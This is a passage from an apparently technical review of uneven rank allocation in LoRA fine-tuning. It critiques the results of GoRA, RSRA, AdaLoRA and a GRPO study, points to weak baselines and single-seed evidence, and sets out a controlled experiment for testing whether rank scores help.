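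The main experiments trained the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B at an average rank of 8. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds:

| Set-up | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 67.78 ± 1.25 | 43.09 ± 0.35 |
| GoRA's starting values, rank 8 everywhere | 72.10 ± 1.12 | 46.55 ± 5.09 |
| GoRA's ranks, B starting at zero | 72.45 ± 1.14 | 46.34 ± 0.61 |
| GoRA, ranks 4 to 32 | 72.88 ± 0.99 | 48.98 ± 2.14 |

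GoRA scored 5.1 points higher than LoRA on GSM8K, but uneven rank added only 0.8 points, less than one standard deviation, when both arms used GoRA's starting values. Uneven rank alone or the starting values alone keeps most of the gain. The two may be substitutes, or the gain may come from a setting that all the GoRA runs share. That setting could be the size of the early updates, because GoRA scales its adapters by α/√r instead of α/r. But an equal-rank baseline with that scaling reached only 68.36, so the scaling can't be the whole explanation unless α also differed. Every method except AdaLoRA used a learning rate of 0.00005, with no separate search.

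GoRA's lead over LoRA on GLUE, tested with T5-Base, is even weaker evidence about rank. GoRA averaged 87.96 and LoRA 82.08, but nearly all of the gap comes from MRPC and CoLA, where LoRA failed to train. It scored 68.38 percent on MRPC and 69.35 percent on CoLA, about what a model gets by always giving the most common answer.

Two methods from 2026 use different scores. LoRA-GA², described earlier, still needs gradients, and separates a layer's sensitivity from the number of directions in its gradient. *RSRA* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses only forward passes. It first gives each layer a share of the rank according to how many directions the layer's activations occupy. To divide that share among the layer's matrices, it adds a random low-rank change to one matrix at a time, with a norm 1 percent of the matrix's own, and measures how far the distribution of the layer's outputs shifts.

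A random change shows how strongly a matrix can affect the activations, but not whether the task requires it to. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the score against trained models. They removed the trained adapters from the top, middle or bottom tenth of matrices by score, and removing the top tenth raised the loss most on all six tasks. The score therefore predicts which adapters the finished model depends on, but this test doesn't show whether those adapters would have benefited from a higher rank.

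### Comparisons with equal rank

RSRA had a higher average score than equal-rank LoRA in all three of its main comparisons. The lead on common-sense questions was 0.35 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.87 for Mistral-7B. On GLUE it was 2.88 points, but 2.0 of those points came from MRPC, where LoRA again scored 68.38 percent.

Published baselines for adaptive methods are no more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' Mistral-7B experiment, GoRA averaged 52.77 percent on common-sense questions and LoRA averaged 69.99, although GoRA beat LoRA in the GoRA paper's own tests. In Kumaravelu and colleagues' experiments, AdaLoRA scored 50.86 percent on MNLI and LoRA scored 81.69. Scores this low seem to come from bad settings, and almost any new method would look good against them.

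Tuning each method separately removes much of this problem. In a 2026 study led by *GoRA*'s first author, He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants, with three model architectures and 22 tasks. The learning rate affected results more than any other setting, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. AdaLoRA's near tie with tuned LoRA in their RoBERTa-base sweep fits this pattern, as do the results of *Learning Rate Matters*. But both studies compare whole methods, so a null result could hide a small benefit from uneven rank.

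Ablations that change the ranks and leave the rest of the method alone are more direct:

| Comparison | Test | Equal rank | Uneven rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA's adapter form | SST-2 | 95.53 | 96.10 |
| AdaLoRA's adapter form | MNLI | 90.62 | 90.77 |
| GoRA's starting values | GSM8K | 72.10 | 72.88 |
| GoRA's starting values | HumanEval | 46.55 | 48.98 |
| PARA, cutting a finished adapter | Four GLUE tasks | 85.97 | 87.80 |
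| Gradient-based ranks under GRPO | GSM8K | 74.5 | 70.0 |

The supervised comparisons all favour uneven rank, but most of the differences are small. The AdaLoRA and GoRA ablations include no learning-rate search for each arm. PARA's result is the most convincing because its two adapters share a training run, but it concerns storage. Equal rank remains the sensible default for a developer about to start a training run. The case for uneven rank is stronger when the adapter has to be small, since an average rank of 4 leaves little spare capacity.

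### Gradient-based ranks under GRPO

The last row of the table comes from *When Gradient Importance Lies* (May 2026), in which Yash Sawant tested whether gradient-based allocation works in reinforcement learning. Sawant trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K for 1,000 steps, using four answers per question and a learning rate of 0.00001. All seven matrices in each of the 28 layers had adapters. Sawant first used rank 32 in every layer and recorded the size of each layer's adapter gradients, then set each layer's rank in proportion to them for a second run. The scaling factor α/r was 2 in every layer, so differences in scale can't explain the results.

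| Ranks | Trainable parameters | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 132 | 66.0% |
| Equal, 32 | 36.9 million | 149 | 74.5% |
| Proportional to gradient, 20–40 | 36.9 million | 140 | 70.0% |
| Random, 16–48 | 36.9 million | 135 | 67.5% |
| Proportional, 70% of the budget | 25.8 million | 130 | 65.0% |

Equal rank did best, but it beat proportional rank by only nine questions. The scores' 95 percent intervals, each about ±6 points, overlap. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.5 points, the same as the difference. Every configuration had one seed.

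All four trained models ended with nearly the same training reward for correct answers, between 0.74 and 0.77. Sawant concludes that moving rank harms generalization without slowing training. Chance variation on a 200-question test could produce the same pattern.

Sawant describes the random ranks as a shuffled copy of the proportional ones, but the published proportional ranks run from 20 to 40 and the random ones from 16 to 48. The random ranks were therefore more uneven as well as placed differently, so the random run's lower score doesn't show that the gradient picked better layers than chance.

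The gradient profile was fairly flat. Layer 15 had the largest share, 4.68 percent, and layer 26 the smallest, 2.15 percent, a ratio of 2.17. Layers 9 to 18 had 43.0 percent of the total, although they make up 36 percent of the layers. The profile was stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first and last 250 steps. The total was split almost evenly between attention (52.2 percent) and the MLP. Among module types, the up projections had the largest share (21.7 percent) and the down projections the smallest (8.9 percent).

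Layers that Sawant gave more rank later received a larger share of the gradient. The correlation between assigned rank and gradient share was 0.97 in the run with random ranks and 0.95 in the run with proportional ranks. Proportional ranks also raised the ratio between the largest and smallest shares from 2.17 to 3.00. Sawant calls this a feedback loop, in which layers with more rank absorb more gradient and the others receive little.

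Simple arithmetic explains most of it. A layer's score adds up the gradient norms of its adapters, and a norm grows with the number of entries. If every direction receives a gradient of similar size, the norm rises with the square root of the rank. Applying that rule to the four layers with published shares gives:

| Layer | Share at rank 32 | New rank | Share predicted by √rank | Measured share |
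|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.53% | 40 | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24 | 2.23% | 20 | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| 1 | 3.09% | 48 | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10 | 3.93% | 16 | 2.78% | 2.85% |

The rule also predicts a ratio of 3.07 between the largest and smallest shares in the proportional run, close to the measured 3.00. For the 70 percent budget, it predicts 3.49, and Sawant measured 3.57. Only layer 1 differs noticeably from the prediction.

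Sawant replies to this objection that the effect persists among query matrices, which have the same shape in every layer. But an adapter of rank 48 still has three times as many parameters as one of rank 16 on the same matrix. Dividing each norm by the square root of the rank would be a better control. The correlation is a good reason not to compare raw adapter gradients across ranks, but it's weak evidence that low-rank layers stopped learning.

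The paper also misdescribes ILA when it contrasts GRPO with SFT. It credits ILA with showing that the top 30 percent of layers carry more than 80 percent of the gradient under SFT, and infers that the largest share is well over 10 times the smallest. But ILA ranks matrices by learned mask scores, not by gradient share, and its 30 percent figure comes from the experiment that trained only the top-ranked matrices. Even if the top 30 percent of layers did carry 80 percent of the gradient, that would guarantee a ratio of only about 9.

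The study has no SFT run on the same model and data, so it can't show that GRPO has a flatter profile than SFT, or that proportional ranks would have helped under SFT. Sawant acknowledges this, along with the single seed and the small test, and presents the result as preliminary. The result still gives developers no reason to expect gradient-based ranks to help in reinforcement learning.

### A fair test of uneven rank

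A better experiment would compare three allocations: equal ranks, ranks from the score under test, and a shuffled copy of those ranks. It would go as follows:

1. **Fix the parameter count.** Count parameters and not units of rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, moving one unit from a key matrix to a gate matrix adds 13,312 parameters.
2. **Shuffle within each module type.** Exchanging ranks among the 32 gate projections, and likewise for the other six types, keeps both the parameter count and the set of ranks the same. This control tests whether the score chose the right layers. To test its choice between module types, add a run that gives every matrix of a type that type's average rank.
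3. **Keep everything else the same.** All arms need the same adapter form, starting values and rule for α. For a method like GoRA, the equal-rank arm should get the gradient-based starting values too.
4. **Tune the learning rate separately for each allocation.** Use a validation set, and extend the search if the best rate is at the edge of the range.
5. **Repeat the final runs with at least five seeds.** Draw a new shuffle for each seed, so that one lucky or unlucky arrangement can't decide the result.
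6. **Evaluate once on held-out questions.** Near 75 percent accuracy, a gap of 2 points between independent scores reaches two standard errors only with about 3,750 questions. Comparing the models question by question usually needs fewer.

The three main arms take 30 runs, with five for learning rates and five for final seeds in each arm. Running the whole set under both SFT and GRPO, from the same checkpoint and on the same problems, would also test Sawant's claim that the training objective matters.

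If the scored ranks beat both equal and shuffled ranks, the score identifies layers that need more capacity. If scored and shuffled ranks do equally well and both beat equal rank, the benefit comes from the mix of ranks or how they are divided between module types, not from which layers get the higher ranks. If equal rank matches the scored ranks, the developer can skip the scoring step.
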